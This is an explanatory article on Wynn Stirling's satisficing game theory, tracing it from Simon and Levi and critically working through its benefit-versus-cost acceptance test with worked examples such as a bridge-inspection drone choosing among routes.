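# Satisficing games: accepting options by separate measures of benefit and cost

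## Where the idea of scoring benefit and cost separately comes from

Satisficing game theory is a method of decision making for artificial agents such as robots, automatic controllers and negotiating software. Wynn Stirling, an electrical engineer at Brigham Young University, developed it with several colleagues starting in the early 1990s. The agent gives each option a benefit score for how well it serves the goal and a separate cost score. It accepts every option whose benefit score is at least a chosen multiple of its cost score. Often several options pass, and the agent takes one of them.

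Suppose a warehouse robot with a half-empty battery has an order for a spare part on a far shelf. Delivering the part is worth 10 units to the warehouse, and the trip would drain charge worth 4. A program can establish that the trip is worth its cost without listing everything else the robot might do. It would have to consider all the alternatives to establish that the trip is the best use of the battery. Most decision theory deals with which option is best, whereas Stirling's method starts with whether an option is worth its cost.

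### Maximizing and satisficing

The standard rule for choosing under risk is to maximize expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then picks the option with the highest total. Suppose the robot has two options besides the far shelf. A near shelf holds the part half of the time and the trip there has a cost of 1, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Recharging before the trip cuts the cost to 2 but makes the delivery late, which lowers its worth to 7, so the total is 7 − 2 = 5. The far shelf gives 10 − 4 = 6, so a maximizing robot goes there.

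The economist Herbert Simon thought that this rule was too demanding for any real decision maker, because it requires a definite payoff for every outcome, a complete ranking of the payoffs, and probabilities for whatever is uncertain. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he found no evidence that people carry out such computations in choices of any complexity, and he proposed that they simplify. Someone selling a house may treat any offer of at least $15,000 as satisfactory and anything lower as unsatisfactory, then accept the first satisfactory offer. Simon called this threshold the "aspiration level", a term from psychology, and later called the whole procedure satisficing. He answered the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 by pointing out that offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next.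 Satisficing can also save a great deal of effort. Simon cut the lines of play he had to examine in two chess middle games from roughly 10²⁴ to fewer than 100 by looking only for clearly won positions.

Stirling kept Simon's word "satisficing" but rejected the aspiration level. In *Satisficing Equilibria*, Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002) call such levels arbitrary. If the level is too low, the agent gives up performance for no reason, and if it is too high, nothing qualifies. With an aspiration level of 4, the robot settles for the near shelf if it examines that shelf first, and with a level of 7 it finds no acceptable option. To set a level that is demanding but within reach, a designer would have to know that the most the robot can get is 6, which means solving the maximization problem that satisficing was meant to avoid. Stirling and colleagues point out that the difficulty grows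 with several agents, because what satisfies one agent may depend on what satisfies another.

The complaint is fair in that Simon gave no general procedure for setting the starting level, though in an appendix to the 1955 paper he works out a rational way to determine the house seller's acceptance price. In a draft of the same title, Simon (1953) suggested that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. He called this principle vague and left the question of how to set the level rationally to a later paper. Still, a robot that began with a level of 7 and lowered it after each failed search would reach an acceptable option without first computing the optimum. There is also evidence that such levels can work well in practice. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than sixty years of research and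 concluded that satisficing is typically inferior to optimizing where the agent knows the options, outcomes and probabilities, but can be highly effective where it cannot know them or cannot compute the best option. Stirling's argument is therefore a reason to look for a standard that does not need an aspiration level, but it does not show that aspiration levels fail.

### Cost-benefit analysis and Levi's theory of belief

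One model for such a standard was cost-benefit analysis. Economists took it up in the 1930s, and Stirling and Moon, in *A Praxeology for Rational Negotiation* (2001), trace its formal practice to the evaluation of flood-control policies. The analyst expresses all of a project's benefits and costs in money and approves the project if the benefits are greater. A dam can pass this test even if another dam would have been better. Stirling and Moon value the procedure's simplicity but object that adding everyone's gains and losses into one total hides the interests of particular people. The procedure also requires a common unit. Money may work for dams, but there are no obvious prices for a controller to use when it weighs accurate steering against fuel.

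The common unit came from philosophy. *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), by Isaac Levi, who worked in the American pragmatist tradition, sets out a theory of how an inquirer should revise beliefs. Levi's inquirer aims to avoid error, ruling out propositions that do not deserve to stay and keeping all others as serious possibilities. This is more modest than the usual aim of justifying a proposition as true before adding it. How much a proposition tells the inquirer also matters, because a safe but empty statement does little to answer a question. Stirling and colleagues quote Karl Popper's remark that science looks for "interesting truth".

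Levi therefore judged every proposition by two measures, its subjective probability of being true and the informational value of rejecting it. The second is high when the proposition offers little of the kind of information that the question calls for. In *A Theory of Satisficing Decisions and Control*, Goodrich, Stirling and Frost (1998) give the example of rival scientific theories, where agreement with observation supports a theory's truth, while simplicity, explanatory power and predictive power bear on its informational value. Both measures are non-negative and sum to one over the rival propositions, as probabilities do, so Levi could compare them directly. He kept a proposition when its probability was at least a set multiple of the informational value of rejecting it.

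Take a machine that stops at irregular intervals, and three rival explanations:

| Explanation | Probability | Informational value of rejecting it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worn bearing | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| A loose cable | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Some other fault | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 |

"Some other fault" is likely but gives the mechanic almost no information, so rejecting it has a high value. With a multiple of 1, the mechanic keeps the bearing and the unspecified fault and drops the cable. With a multiple of 1.4, the thresholds become 0.28, 0.42 and 0.7, and the mechanic keeps only the bearing, although it is half as probable as the unspecified fault.

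Levi derived the test from expected epistemic utility, his term for a value he assigned to whole sets of propositions. When the multiple is 1, a set's value is the sum of its propositions' differences in the last column. Including the bearing or the unspecified fault raises the sum and including the cable lowers it, so the set with the highest value contains exactly the propositions that pass the test individually.

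### From belief to action

Stirling's group adopted the mathematics but changed what the two measures stood for. In their first full account for controllers, Goodrich and colleagues widened truth to "accuracy", meaning conformity to a given standard. In an inquiry the standard is truth, and in a control problem it is the controller's goal, such as holding a temperature at a set point. They replaced informational value with "liability", meaning exposure to something undesirable, such as effort, hazard or fuel use.

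By 2002, Stirling and colleagues had changed the terms again, calling the benefit measure selectability and the cost measure rejectability. They present success as the natural counterpart of truth, since an agent wants to do what works just as an inquirer wants to believe what is true. They also reason that an agent has a limited amount of money, energy, materials or safety to manage, as an inquirer has a limited amount of relevant information. Rejecting an uninformative proposition sharpens the inquiry, and rejecting a wasteful action saves resources for other uses. The informational value of rejection thus becomes its "conservational" value, and Popper's demand for interesting truth becomes a demand for efficient success.

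| | Levi | Goodrich and colleagues | Stirling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts for an option | Probability of truth | Accuracy | Success (selectability) |
| Counts against it | Informational value of rejecting it | Liability | Use of resources (rejectability) |
| Name of the multiple | Boldness | Rejectivity | Boldness |

Stirling and Moon call the multiple the index of caution. Both names fit, though they sound opposed, because raising the multiple makes an agent bolder in rejecting options and therefore more cautious in accepting them.

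"Praxeic" comes from praxeology, the study of practical activity or, as Stirling's group prefers to call it, the science of efficient action. The group calls its utility praxeic because it concerns what to do, whereas Levi's epistemic utility concerned knowledge. The group also stresses that it uses the mathematics of probability unconventionally. A rejectability of 0.4 means that the option accounts for 40 percent of the cost that the agent has spread over all its options, not that something has a 40 percent chance of happening.

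The analogy between explanations and actions is inexact in one respect, because at most one of several mutually exclusive explanations can be true, whereas several actions may achieve the same goal. Stirling and colleagues acknowledge in passing that more than one option might succeed. The formulas work either way, but "share of support for success" is less familiar than "probability of being true", and a designer has to decide what that share means in each application.

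### Extrinsic and intrinsic comparison

Stirling and colleagues claim that the change of standard amounts to a different notion of rationality. An extrinsic comparison, in their terms, sets an option against something outside it. The maximizing robot makes one when it ranks the far shelf's 6 above the 5 for recharging and the 4 for the near shelf. Simon's house seller makes one too, on their account, since the $15,000 is a fixed standard from outside the offer. An intrinsic comparison sets the good side of an option against its bad side, as when the robot weighs the 10 units the far shelf would bring against the 4 the trip would cost. They call a decision intrinsically rational if the gains from making it equal or exceed the losses, provided that both can be expressed in the same units.

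They illustrate the idea with the degrees of comparison in grammar. Maximizing corresponds to the superlative, "best". Rules of thumb correspond to the positive degree, "good", because they rest on the experience of experts and don't explicitly rank options. They argue that decision theory had largely neglected the comparative, "better", which lies between the two. Their slogan for it is "You get what you pay for." Stirling (2003) makes the same claim in terms of information in *Locality*, a chapter of his book on the method. He says that an intrinsic judgment needs information about only one option, while ranking needs complete information about all of them.

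The group's claims for this idea vary from text to text. In the preface to his book, Stirling (2003) makes being good enough the fundamental requirement of rational choice and calls being optimal "a bonus". In the 2002 paper, Stirling and colleagues are more modest. They describe intrinsic rationality as an additional tool for situations in which complexity and uncertainty make maximizing difficult or inappropriate, and say they do not mean it to replace conventional game theory.

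### From control engineering to games

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Its basic device is the payoff matrix, a table that lists each agent's payoff for every combination of actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners who cannot communicate each decide whether to confess and give evidence against the other or to stonewall, that is, to say nothing. With 4 for the best result and 1 for the worst, and the first prisoner's payoff given first, the matrix is:

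| | Second stonewalls | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| First stonewalls | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First confesses | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A combination is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing its own action alone. Mutual confession is the only one here, since a prisoner who switched to stonewalling would drop from 2 to 1. A combination is Pareto optimal if no other combination makes one agent better off without making another worse off. Mutual confession is not Pareto optimal, because both prisoners would gain if both stonewalled. Stirling and colleagues object that such a matrix records only what each individual wants for itself, which leaves no place for concern about how the group fares.

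The work began with single controllers rather than games or groups. In a controller, two aims often conflict: reaching the goal, such as following a path, and limiting effort or time. Engineers usually combine both into one index and minimize it. Goodrich and colleagues argued that for many systems, particularly nonlinear ones, the optimal solution is intractable, too expensive, or dependent on an oversimplified index, so they kept the two aims separate.

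Stirling applied epistemic utility theory to coordinated control in a 1993 paper. Stirling, Goodrich and Frost (1996), in *Procedurally rational decision-making and control*, contrasted utility maximizing with procedural rationality, which lies in the method of deciding. In 2002 the group used "procedural" for rules of thumb and "intrinsic" for its own approach. The general theory appeared in 1998. Goodrich, Stirling and Frost (1999) followed it with *Model Predictive Satisficing Fuzzy Logic Control*, which presented a controller that uses a model's short-term predictions to weigh the gains and losses of each control action.

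Stirling and Goodrich extended the method to several agents in "Satisficing games", also published in 1999. Stirling wrote the 2002 paper with Goodrich, a computer scientist, and Dennis Packard, a philosopher. It combined the single-agent test and the games in one framework and applied them to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In July 2003 Cambridge University Press published Stirling's book *Satisficing Games and Decision Making*, which covers the method in nine chapters for engineers and computer scientists.

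## Scoring the options and applying the acceptance test

Suppose a drone has to inspect the welds on a steel bridge and has enough battery for one flight. It can fly any of five routes, A to E. To apply Stirling's method, its designer decides what counts as success and what counts as cost, then measures every route on both. The program divides each measurement by the total of that measure across all five routes, then compares each route's two shares.

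### From measurements to scores

The designer needs operational definitions of benefit and cost, which specify what to measure. "A thorough inspection" is too vague, so the designer counts the welds that the drone photographs sharply enough to show a crack. For cost, the designer measures the energy of the flight in watt-hours (Wh). Stirling and Moon put this step first in their guidelines for building the scores.

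The definitions of success and cost can determine much of the outcome. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stirling and colleagues define success as a short sentence for the individual and cost as a long sentence for the group. The cost score therefore includes each prisoner's concern for the other before anyone compares options.

For the drone, the measurements and scores are:

| Route | Welds | Selectability (pS) | Energy (Wh) | Rejectability (pR) | pS − pR | Accepted at q = 1 |
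|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0.35 | 135 | 0.45 | −0.10 | No |
| B | 60 | 0.30 | 60 | 0.20 | +0.10 | Yes |
| C | 20 | 0.10 | 12 | 0.04 | +0.06 | Yes |
| D | 6 | 0.03 | 33 | 0.11 | −0.08 | No |
| E | 44 | 0.22 | 60 | 0.20 | +0.02 | Yes |
| Total | 200 | 1.00 | 300 | 1.00 | 0.00 | |

An option's selectability is its share of the support for reaching the goal, ignoring cost. Route A photographs 70 welds, and the counts for all five routes add up to 200, so its selectability is 70/200 = 0.35. An option's rejectability is its share of the cost, risk or resource use, ignoring success. Route A's is 135/300 = 0.45. Each column of shares is a mass function, a list of non-negative numbers, one per option, that sum to one.

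The acceptance test keeps an option u if

pS(u) ≥ q · pR(u),

where the multiple q is the caution index. At q = 1 the drone accepts B, C and E, and these routes form its satisficing set. It rejects A, which photographs the most welds, because A takes 45 percent of the energy for 35 percent of the welds. Route C photographs only 20 welds but passes easily because it uses so little energy.

The right-hand side of the test is a threshold that differs from option to option. In *Satisficing Revisited*, Goodrich, Stirling and Boer (1999) use this to connect the rule to Simon's. They treat the cost of choosing an option as the payoff for rejecting it. Simon's aspiration level is then the special case in which that payoff is the same for every option. If all five routes used the same energy, each would have a rejectability of 0.20, and the drone would accept every route with a selectability of at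 least 0.20, which means A, B and E.

Sometimes a designer has only rankings. In the chapter *Equanimity*, Stirling (2003) describes a car buyer who ranks five vehicles by performance, reliability and affordability. Turning ranks into shares can distort the scores, because ranks don't show how far apart the options are. If the drone's designer gave the routes 5 points down to 1 by number of welds and divided each score by 15, the total, route D's selectability would rise from 0.03 to 0.07, although it still photographs only 6 welds. The drone would accept the same three routes, but E would pass only by a tie, 0.20 against 0.20.

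A designer can also estimate the scores from what people do. Goodrich, Stirling and Boer put volunteers in a driving simulator with cruise control on and had another vehicle cut in at random intervals. The drivers had to decide whether to brake or leave cruise control on. The researchers scored the benefit of not braking by how fast the car was closing on the vehicle ahead. The score was the proportion of non-braking cases with a higher closing rate, so it fell as the closing rate rose. The cost score was the proportion of braking cases with a longer time gap to the vehicle ahead, which meant that shorter gaps had higher costs.

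With the multiple that gave the fewest errors, comparing the two scores misclassified about 10 percent of the simulator samples. In fifty trials with professional drivers on a closed test track, the comparison gave one false alarm and missed no braking. The researchers chose the multiple to fit the drivers' decisions in both experiments, so the results show that two separate scores can describe when drivers brake but are weaker evidence that the rule can predict it. The driving scores run from 0 to 1 but, unlike the drone's, do not sum to one over a list of options.

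### Why each list sums to one

The warehouse robot could compare 10 units of benefit with 4 units of cost because both were in the same unit. The drone's designer measures benefit in welds and cost in watt-hours, which can't be compared directly. Dividing each measurement by its total turns both into shares, which the program can compare.

Stirling and colleagues explain the cost measure by saying that the agent has "a unit of resource consumption" to divide among its options. For the drone, the unit stands for the 300 Wh it would use if it flew every route once. Route A gets 0.45 of the unit, which leaves 0.55 for the other four. The drone flies only one route, so it will never use the whole unit, which serves only to compare the routes' energy use.

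The usual assumption is that every option has a rejectability above zero, meaning that no option is entirely free of cost or risk. One practical reason to assume this is that an option scoring zero on both measures passes at any q. If the designer added "stay on the ground" to the list, with no welds and no energy, the drone would always accept it, because 0 ≥ 0.

Once benefits and costs are converted to shares, the scores no longer show how large they are. If every route used ten times as much energy, the rejectabilities would stay the same and the drone would still accept B, C and E, even if no inspection were worth that much energy. At q = 1 some route always passes, because both columns sum to one and the differences between them cannot all be negative. Passing at q = 1 shows that a route gives at least as much benefit per unit of cost as the list as a whole, but not that it is worth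 flying. A designer who knows what the welds and the energy are worth in money can set q to the total cost divided by the total benefit, which makes the test equivalent to comparing each route's benefit and cost in money.

### Deriving the test from praxeic utility

The comparison of shares is plausible by itself, but Stirling's group also derives it from a utility function called praxeic utility, which assigns a value to each set of options the agent might keep. The drone has 32 possible sets, from keeping no route to keeping all five. Each set's value is a weighted sum of how well it serves two aims, avoiding failure and conserving resources. *Satisficing, preferences, and social interaction* (Stirling and Felin, 2016) still describes satisficing as a tradeoff between these aims.

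Call the set of kept options K, and suppose for the moment that a particular option u would succeed. The agent avoids failure as long as it has not rejected u. An indicator function expresses this:

I_K(u) = 1 if u is in K, and 0 if it is not.

The indicator treats all successes as equal and all failures as equal. Stirling and colleagues call it "very even-handed" and rely on rejectability to make one option less desirable than another.

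The second aim is to conserve resources. The agent conserves the part of the unit of cost that belongs to the options it rejects:

1 − Σ pR(v), summed over every v in K.

If the drone keeps B, C and E, it conserves 1 − (0.20 + 0.04 + 0.20) = 0.56 of its resources, which is the sum of the values for the rejected options, A (0.45) and D (0.11). This agrees with Stirling and Moon's statement that rejecting u conserves pR(u) of the agent's resources. The 2002 paper gives the amount as 1 − pR(u), but by its own formula the agent conserves that amount by rejecting everything except u.

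A weight α between 0 and 1 expresses how much the agent cares about avoiding failure, and the rest of the weight goes to conserving resources. The praxeic utility of keeping K when u would succeed is

φ(K, u) = α · I_K(u) + (1 − α) · (1 − Σ pR(v)), summed over v in K.

With α = 1/2, the agent weights both equally. Suppose the drone keeps B, C and E. If B would succeed, the utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.78. If A would succeed instead, the drone has rejected the successful route, and the utility is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28.

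An agent with equal concern for both aims that knew B would succeed should keep only B, which would give it 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90. Usually the agent doesn't know this, so it weights the utility for each possible u by pS(u) and adds up the results. The selectabilities of B, C and E sum to 0.62 and those of A and D to 0.38, so the expected praxeic utility of keeping B, C and E is 0.62 × 0.78 + 0.38 × 0.28 = 0.59. In general,

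expected φ(K) = α · Σ pS(u) + (1 − α) · (1 − Σ pR(u)), with both sums over u in K.

The indicator removes every option outside K from the first sum. The conserved amount is the same whichever option would succeed, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

The last step is to simplify. Subtracting the constant 1 − α and dividing by α, which must be above zero, changes the values but not the order of the sets. What remains is

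Σ [pS(u) − q · pR(u)], summed over u in K, where q = (1 − α)/α.

As with Levi's sum of differences, the total is highest when the set contains every option with a positive term and none with a negative one. An option whose term is zero does not change the total, and the group keeps it to get the largest of the best sets. This set therefore contains every option for which pS(u) ≥ q · pR(u), which is the acceptance test. Equal concern, α = 1/2, gives q = 1.

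Some of the drone's 32 sets compare as follows at α = 1/2:

| Routes kept | Selectability kept | Cost conserved | Expected praxeic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| B, C | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| B, C, E | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| A, B, C, E | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| All five | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Adding E to B and C increases selectability by 0.22 and cost by 0.20, which raises the utility slightly. Adding A as well increases selectability by 0.35 and cost by 0.45, which lowers the utility.

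The derivation itself uses maximization, since it picks the set with the highest expected utility. Stirling and colleagues acknowledge this in a note and add that the set's members need not be best in any respect.

A more serious difficulty is that the formula adds up the costs of all the options in a set, while the drone will fly only one of them. If it flies B, it uses 60 Wh whether or not it kept E on the list. Levi's inquirer, by contrast, does hold all the surviving explanations open at once, and each rejection narrows the inquiry further. For an agent that takes a single action, the conserved 0.56 is not energy left in the battery, and praxeic utility makes most sense as a way to value a shortlist. The derivation shows that the test is consistent with a definite weighting of two aims, but it gives little reason to adopt the test to a designer who did not already find it sensible to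 compare the shares.

### Shares and chances

The scores look like probabilities, and the group calls the acceptance test the praxeic likelihood ratio test, after a standard statistical test that compares how probable some data would be under two hypotheses. The drone's test shares only the ratio form, since pS(u) ≥ q · pR(u) is the same as pS(u)/pR(u) ≥ q when the rejectability is above zero. It does not explain data or compare hypotheses.

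An option's selectability is not its chance of success. Route B's selectability is 0.30, yet the drone could be almost certain to photograph all 60 of B's welds. Even if a designer starts from real chances of success, dividing them by their total keeps only their relative sizes. Two routes that each succeed nine times in ten get selectabilities of 0.5 each, and so do two routes that each succeed one time in ten. The expectation in the derivation is a true average only when exactly one option would succeed and pS gives the probability that it is u. Otherwise, as when several options would succeed, pS is a set of weights.

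In their 1998 paper on controllers, Goodrich and colleagues write that neither of their two measures represents a belief about what will happen. They describe the measures as a utility and an "inutility" that have the structure of probabilities. Uncertainty enters their theory separately, through the state of nature, their term for conditions such as disturbances that affect how well a control action works. They score the actions for each possible state and then average the scores, weighting each state by its probability.

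The drone's designer could treat wind this way. Suppose route A had a rejectability of 0.40 in still air and 0.50 in wind, and the forecast made the two equally likely. Its expected rejectability would be 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.45. The multiplier 0.5 is a probability, while 0.40, 0.50 and 0.45 are shares of cost.

Stirling and Felin cite earlier work, from 1973 and 1996, that interpreted normalized utility functions as probability mass functions. In *Praxeology*, the chapter of his book that introduces the mathematics, Stirling (2003) says that the method uses utility theory, probability theory and calculus, as expected utility theory does, but structures and applies them differently. The probability form makes the two scores comparable. It also lets a designer average over uncertain conditions and, with several agents, use the rules for joint and conditional probabilities.

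### Errors in the scores

The arithmetic works for any non-negative numbers with a total above zero, so the designer cannot use it to check whether they have measured the right things. Three mistakes can change which options the agent accepts.

#### Counting one consideration twice

Suppose route E runs under the bridge deck, where gusts make the motors work harder. E's 60 Wh already includes the extra energy. A designer who considers the flight inefficient might also subtract 12 welds from E's success score, which counts the same energy twice. E's selectability would then fall to 32/188 = 0.17, below its rejectability of 0.20, and the drone would reject E even though the route still photographs 44 welds and uses 60 Wh.

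Deducting the 12 welds would be correct if the gusts blurred 12 photographs. Gusts can affect both cost and success, and a blurred photograph reduces success however much energy the flight uses. To check, the designer can score success again as if energy use didn't matter. If any selectability changes, it included part of the cost.

Goodrich and colleagues require the two measures to be "developed independently", meaning that the designer can assign each score without consulting the other. In the driving study, for example, the benefit came from the closing rate and the cost from the time gap. Benefit and cost can still be related, since a longer route may well yield photographs of more welds and also use more energy.

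#### Leaving out a harm

Suppose route B crosses a busy footpath, where a falling drone could injure someone. If the designer bases the cost score on energy alone, the score omits this danger and B passes by the largest margin of any route. Stirling and colleagues count exposure to hazard as a cost, so by their definition the designer has scored B wrongly. The indicator treats all failures alike, so any harm left out of rejectability is left out of the whole calculation.

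If the operator judges the danger to be as bad as using another 100 Wh, B's cost rises to 160 and the total to 400:

| Route | Rejectability, energy only | Rejectability with the danger on B | Accepted with the danger on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.34 | Yes |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | No |
| C | 0.04 | 0.03 | Yes |
| D | 0.11 | 0.08 | No |
| E | 0.20 | 0.15 | Yes |

B now fails, as it should. But A now passes, even though it photographs the same welds and uses the same energy as before, because B's larger share makes the other routes' shares smaller. So leaving out one option's harm can make the agent misjudge another option. This also qualifies Stirling's claim that an intrinsic judgment needs information about only one option, because the two scores compared for A can't be calculated without the totals for the whole list.

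The first version of the scores gave the designer no sign that the danger was missing, since the shares still summed to one. The designer is more likely to discover the omission when someone who knows the site objects to a route the drone has accepted. A designer can look for such omissions beforehand by asking who or what each route could damage and checking that its cost includes that damage.

#### Adding costs that have no common unit

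The 100 Wh for the danger on the footpath was a judgment about how much energy it would be worth spending to avoid that danger. A designer might try to do without this judgment by simply adding two measurements together. Suppose the chance of a crash that injures someone is 400 in a million flights on B and 100 in a million on each of the other routes. The designer can write B's risk as 0.0004 or as 400 per million, and the accepted routes depend on which:

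| Cost score | pR for A | B | C | D | E | Accepted at q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy + risk as a fraction | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.20 | B, C, E |
| Energy + risk per million flights | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | A, E |
| Average of energy share and risk share | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 | A, C, E |

In the first row, the risk number is too small to have a visible effect. In the second, it outweighs the energy on most routes, and C narrowly fails because its rejectability before rounding is 0.102. The danger is the same in both rows, but its unit is different. If changing the unit of one cost changes which options the agent accepts, the designer has added quantities that do not share a unit.

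The last row avoids the problem by converting energy and risk into shares separately and then averaging them. The result no longer depends on the units, but weighting the shares equally is still a judgment. It implies that the total risk on all five routes matters as much as their 300 Wh of energy, which few operators would believe after considering that a pedestrian could be injured. Converting to shares doesn't determine the weights, so the designer has to choose them and be able to defend them. If no energy saving could justify a particular danger, it is safer to remove the route before scoring than to give the danger a weight, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite cost.

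## Setting the threshold and choosing among the accepted options

At q = 1, the inspection drone has three acceptable routes, B, C and E, but it can fly only one. Its designer still has to set q and give the drone a way to pick one of the acceptable routes.

### How the accepted set changes with q

An option's selectability divided by its rejectability is the highest q at which it still passes. The drone's ratios are 0.78 for A, 1.50 for B, 2.50 for C, 0.27 for D and 1.10 for E, so raising q removes the routes one at a time:

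| Value of q | Accepted routes |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.27 | A, B, C, D, E |
| Above 0.27, up to 0.78 | A, B, C, E |
| Above 0.78, up to 1.10 | B, C, E |
| Above 1.10, up to 1.50 | B, C |
| Above 1.50, up to 2.50 | C |
| Above 2.50 | None |

A designer can choose q by setting α, the weight on avoiding failure in praxeic utility. Lowering α from 0.50 to 0.45 raises q from 1 to 1.22, which removes route E, but few designers could say confidently which of the two weights is right.

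Tchangani, Bouzarour-Amokrane and Pérès (2012), in *Evaluation Model in Decision Analysis*, suggest raising q when too many options pass and lowering it when none do. This is easy to apply, but the threshold then depends on how many options the designer wants on the shortlist. Simon's searcher similarly lowers an aspiration level when no option meets it. The value q = 1 has a clear meaning, which is that the two aims get equal weight. Any other value could be criticized as arbitrary, as Stirling's group criticized aspiration levels, unless the designer can justify the weight it implies.

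### Why something always passes when q is 1 or less

If q is at most 1, at least one option passes the test. Suppose instead that every option failed. Then pS(u) < q · pR(u) for every option u. Each set of shares sums to 1, so adding these inequalities over all options gives 1 < q, which contradicts the assumption that q is at most 1. Stirling and colleagues give this proof in their 2002 paper.

The highest q that leaves at least one accepted option on every list is 1. Some lists allow a higher q, such as the drone's, which has an accepted option up to q = 2.5. But if all the options on a list have the same ratio of benefit to cost, each one's selectability equals its rejectability, so they all pass at q = 1 and fail at any higher q.

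The proof uses only the fact that the shares sum to one. It therefore also covers a list on which every option does more harm than good. Wedley, Choo and Wijnmalen (2003), in *Benefit/Cost Priorities*, work through such a case. They were studying the analytic hierarchy process, a method that turns a person's pairwise comparisons into weights, which usually sum to one. Analysts who use it often derive one set of weights for benefits and another for costs, then divide the first by the second. An office has to choose between three word-processing machines:

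| Machine | Benefit | Cost | Benefit share | Cost share | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanier | $4,200 | $8,100 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Syntrex | $3,700 | $4,200 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 1.32 |
| Qyx | $2,100 | $2,700 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 1.17 |

All three machines cost more than they are worth, yet Syntrex and Qyx have ratios above 1, so Stirling's test would accept both at q = 1. This happens because shares do not show how large the costs are. *Magnitude adjustment for analytic hierarchy process benefit/cost ratios* (2001) had already warned that ratios of separately derived weights are likely to mislead.

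This conflicts with Stirling and colleagues' remark that "there are no bad choices" among the accepted options because each one's benefits outweigh its costs. At q = 1 the remark is true if the total benefit of all the options is at least their total cost, since an accepted option's ratio of benefit to cost is at least that of the whole list. The test does not check whether total benefit is at least total cost.

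The same paper suggests that an agent unable to find a good enough option may reconsider what it is willing to do. It might switch on more sensors, use more computing power or consult other sources of information to widen its options. The group sees this as an advantage over ranking, which always yields a best option and so can never show that the whole list is inadequate. But the accepted set can be empty only when q is above 1, and even then the options need not be poor. Five equally excellent routes would all fail at q = 1.01, as would five equally wasteful ones. An empty set means that no option stands out from the rest by the required factor. This fits better with another of the group's remarks, that a decision is "a tense one" when no ratio of benefit to cost points to a clear choice.

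### Guarding against a list of bad options

Raising q to some round number above 1 does not reliably solve the problem. At q = 1.2, the office would still buy the Syntrex. The cut-off that works is again total cost divided by total benefit, which Wedley and colleagues credit to Bernhard and Canada (1990). For the machines it is 15,000/10,000 = 1.5, and none of them reaches it. Wedley and colleagues point out that anyone who knows both totals in money could do an ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. They propose asking an easier question: how many times greater is one option's benefit than its own cost?

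The drone's operator could answer that question for route B, whose ratio of shares is 1.5. If the photographs from B are worth twice the energy, this ratio is twice the break-even value, so q is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and route A passes as well. If the photographs are worth only half the energy, q is 1.5/0.5 = 3 and the drone rejects all five routes. This single judgment sets q for the whole list, but the designer loses the guarantee that something passes and has to recalculate q whenever the list changes.

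A designer might instead add "do nothing" as an option, which scores zero on both measures and so always passes. Adding it leaves the totals unchanged, so any harmful option that passed before still passes. Whether the drone stays on the ground then depends on how it picks from the accepted set. If it picks the option with the lowest cost, it never flies, however useful an inspection would be. If it picks the option with the largest difference between the two shares at q = 1, it flies whenever the routes' ratios differ at all, because some route then has a difference above zero. The extra option is useful mainly with a break-even q, because it is then the only option accepted when all the others are bad.

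Doing nothing may also have a cost, such as the risk of leaving a cracked weld undiscovered. Once the designer counts that cost, "do nothing" has positive rejectability and zero selectability, so it fails at every q above zero, even if every route is worse.

The most direct remedy is to stop converting the scores to shares and compare benefit with cost in one unit. If a sharp photograph of a weld is worth 0.8 Wh, route C brings 16 Wh of benefit for 12 Wh of energy and passes at q = 1. Route B brings only 48 Wh for 60 Wh and fails, as do the other three. If a photograph is worth 0.5 Wh, nothing passes, and here the empty set does mean that no flight is worthwhile. This is cost-benefit analysis, which requires a common unit. The scores also lose their probability form. Tchangani (2009), in *Evaluation model for multiattributes-multiagents decision making*, argues that they strictly need that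 form only for computing joint scores when the decision makers influence one another. A designer with a single drone therefore loses less than one with a fleet.

### How the other options affect the test

Let s(u) be an option's measured benefit and r(u) its measured cost, before conversion to shares. Substituting s(u)/Σs for selectability and r(u)/Σr for rejectability turns the acceptance test into

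s(u)/r(u) ≥ q · Σs/Σr,

where each sum covers the whole list. The fraction on the right is an average of the options' own ratios of benefit to cost, in which each option counts in proportion to its cost:

Σs/Σr = Σ pR(u) · s(u)/r(u).

At q = 1, an option passes if its ratio is at least this average. At least one option is therefore guaranteed to pass, because the ratios cannot all be below their average.

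The drone's average is 200 welds for 300 Wh, or 0.67 welds per Wh. Route E passes with 0.73 and route A fails with 0.52. Now suppose the designer adds a sixth route, F, which photographs no welds and uses 300 Wh, as much as the other five together. The average falls to 200/600 = 0.33, and route A passes, although nothing about A has changed. Other changes to the list can have the opposite effect:

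| Change to the original list | Average, welds per Wh | Accepted at q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | B, C, E |
| Add route F (0 welds, 300 Wh) | 0.33 | A, B, C, E |
| Add twenty near-copies of C | 1.11 | C and its copies |
| Cut A's energy from 135 to 88 Wh | 0.79 | A, B, C |

The third row matters in practice for a program that generates its own options. If a route planner happens to produce many slight variations of one short, efficient flight, the drone rejects B, which photographs three times as many welds. In the last row, a designer improves A until it just passes, which raises the average enough to exclude E.

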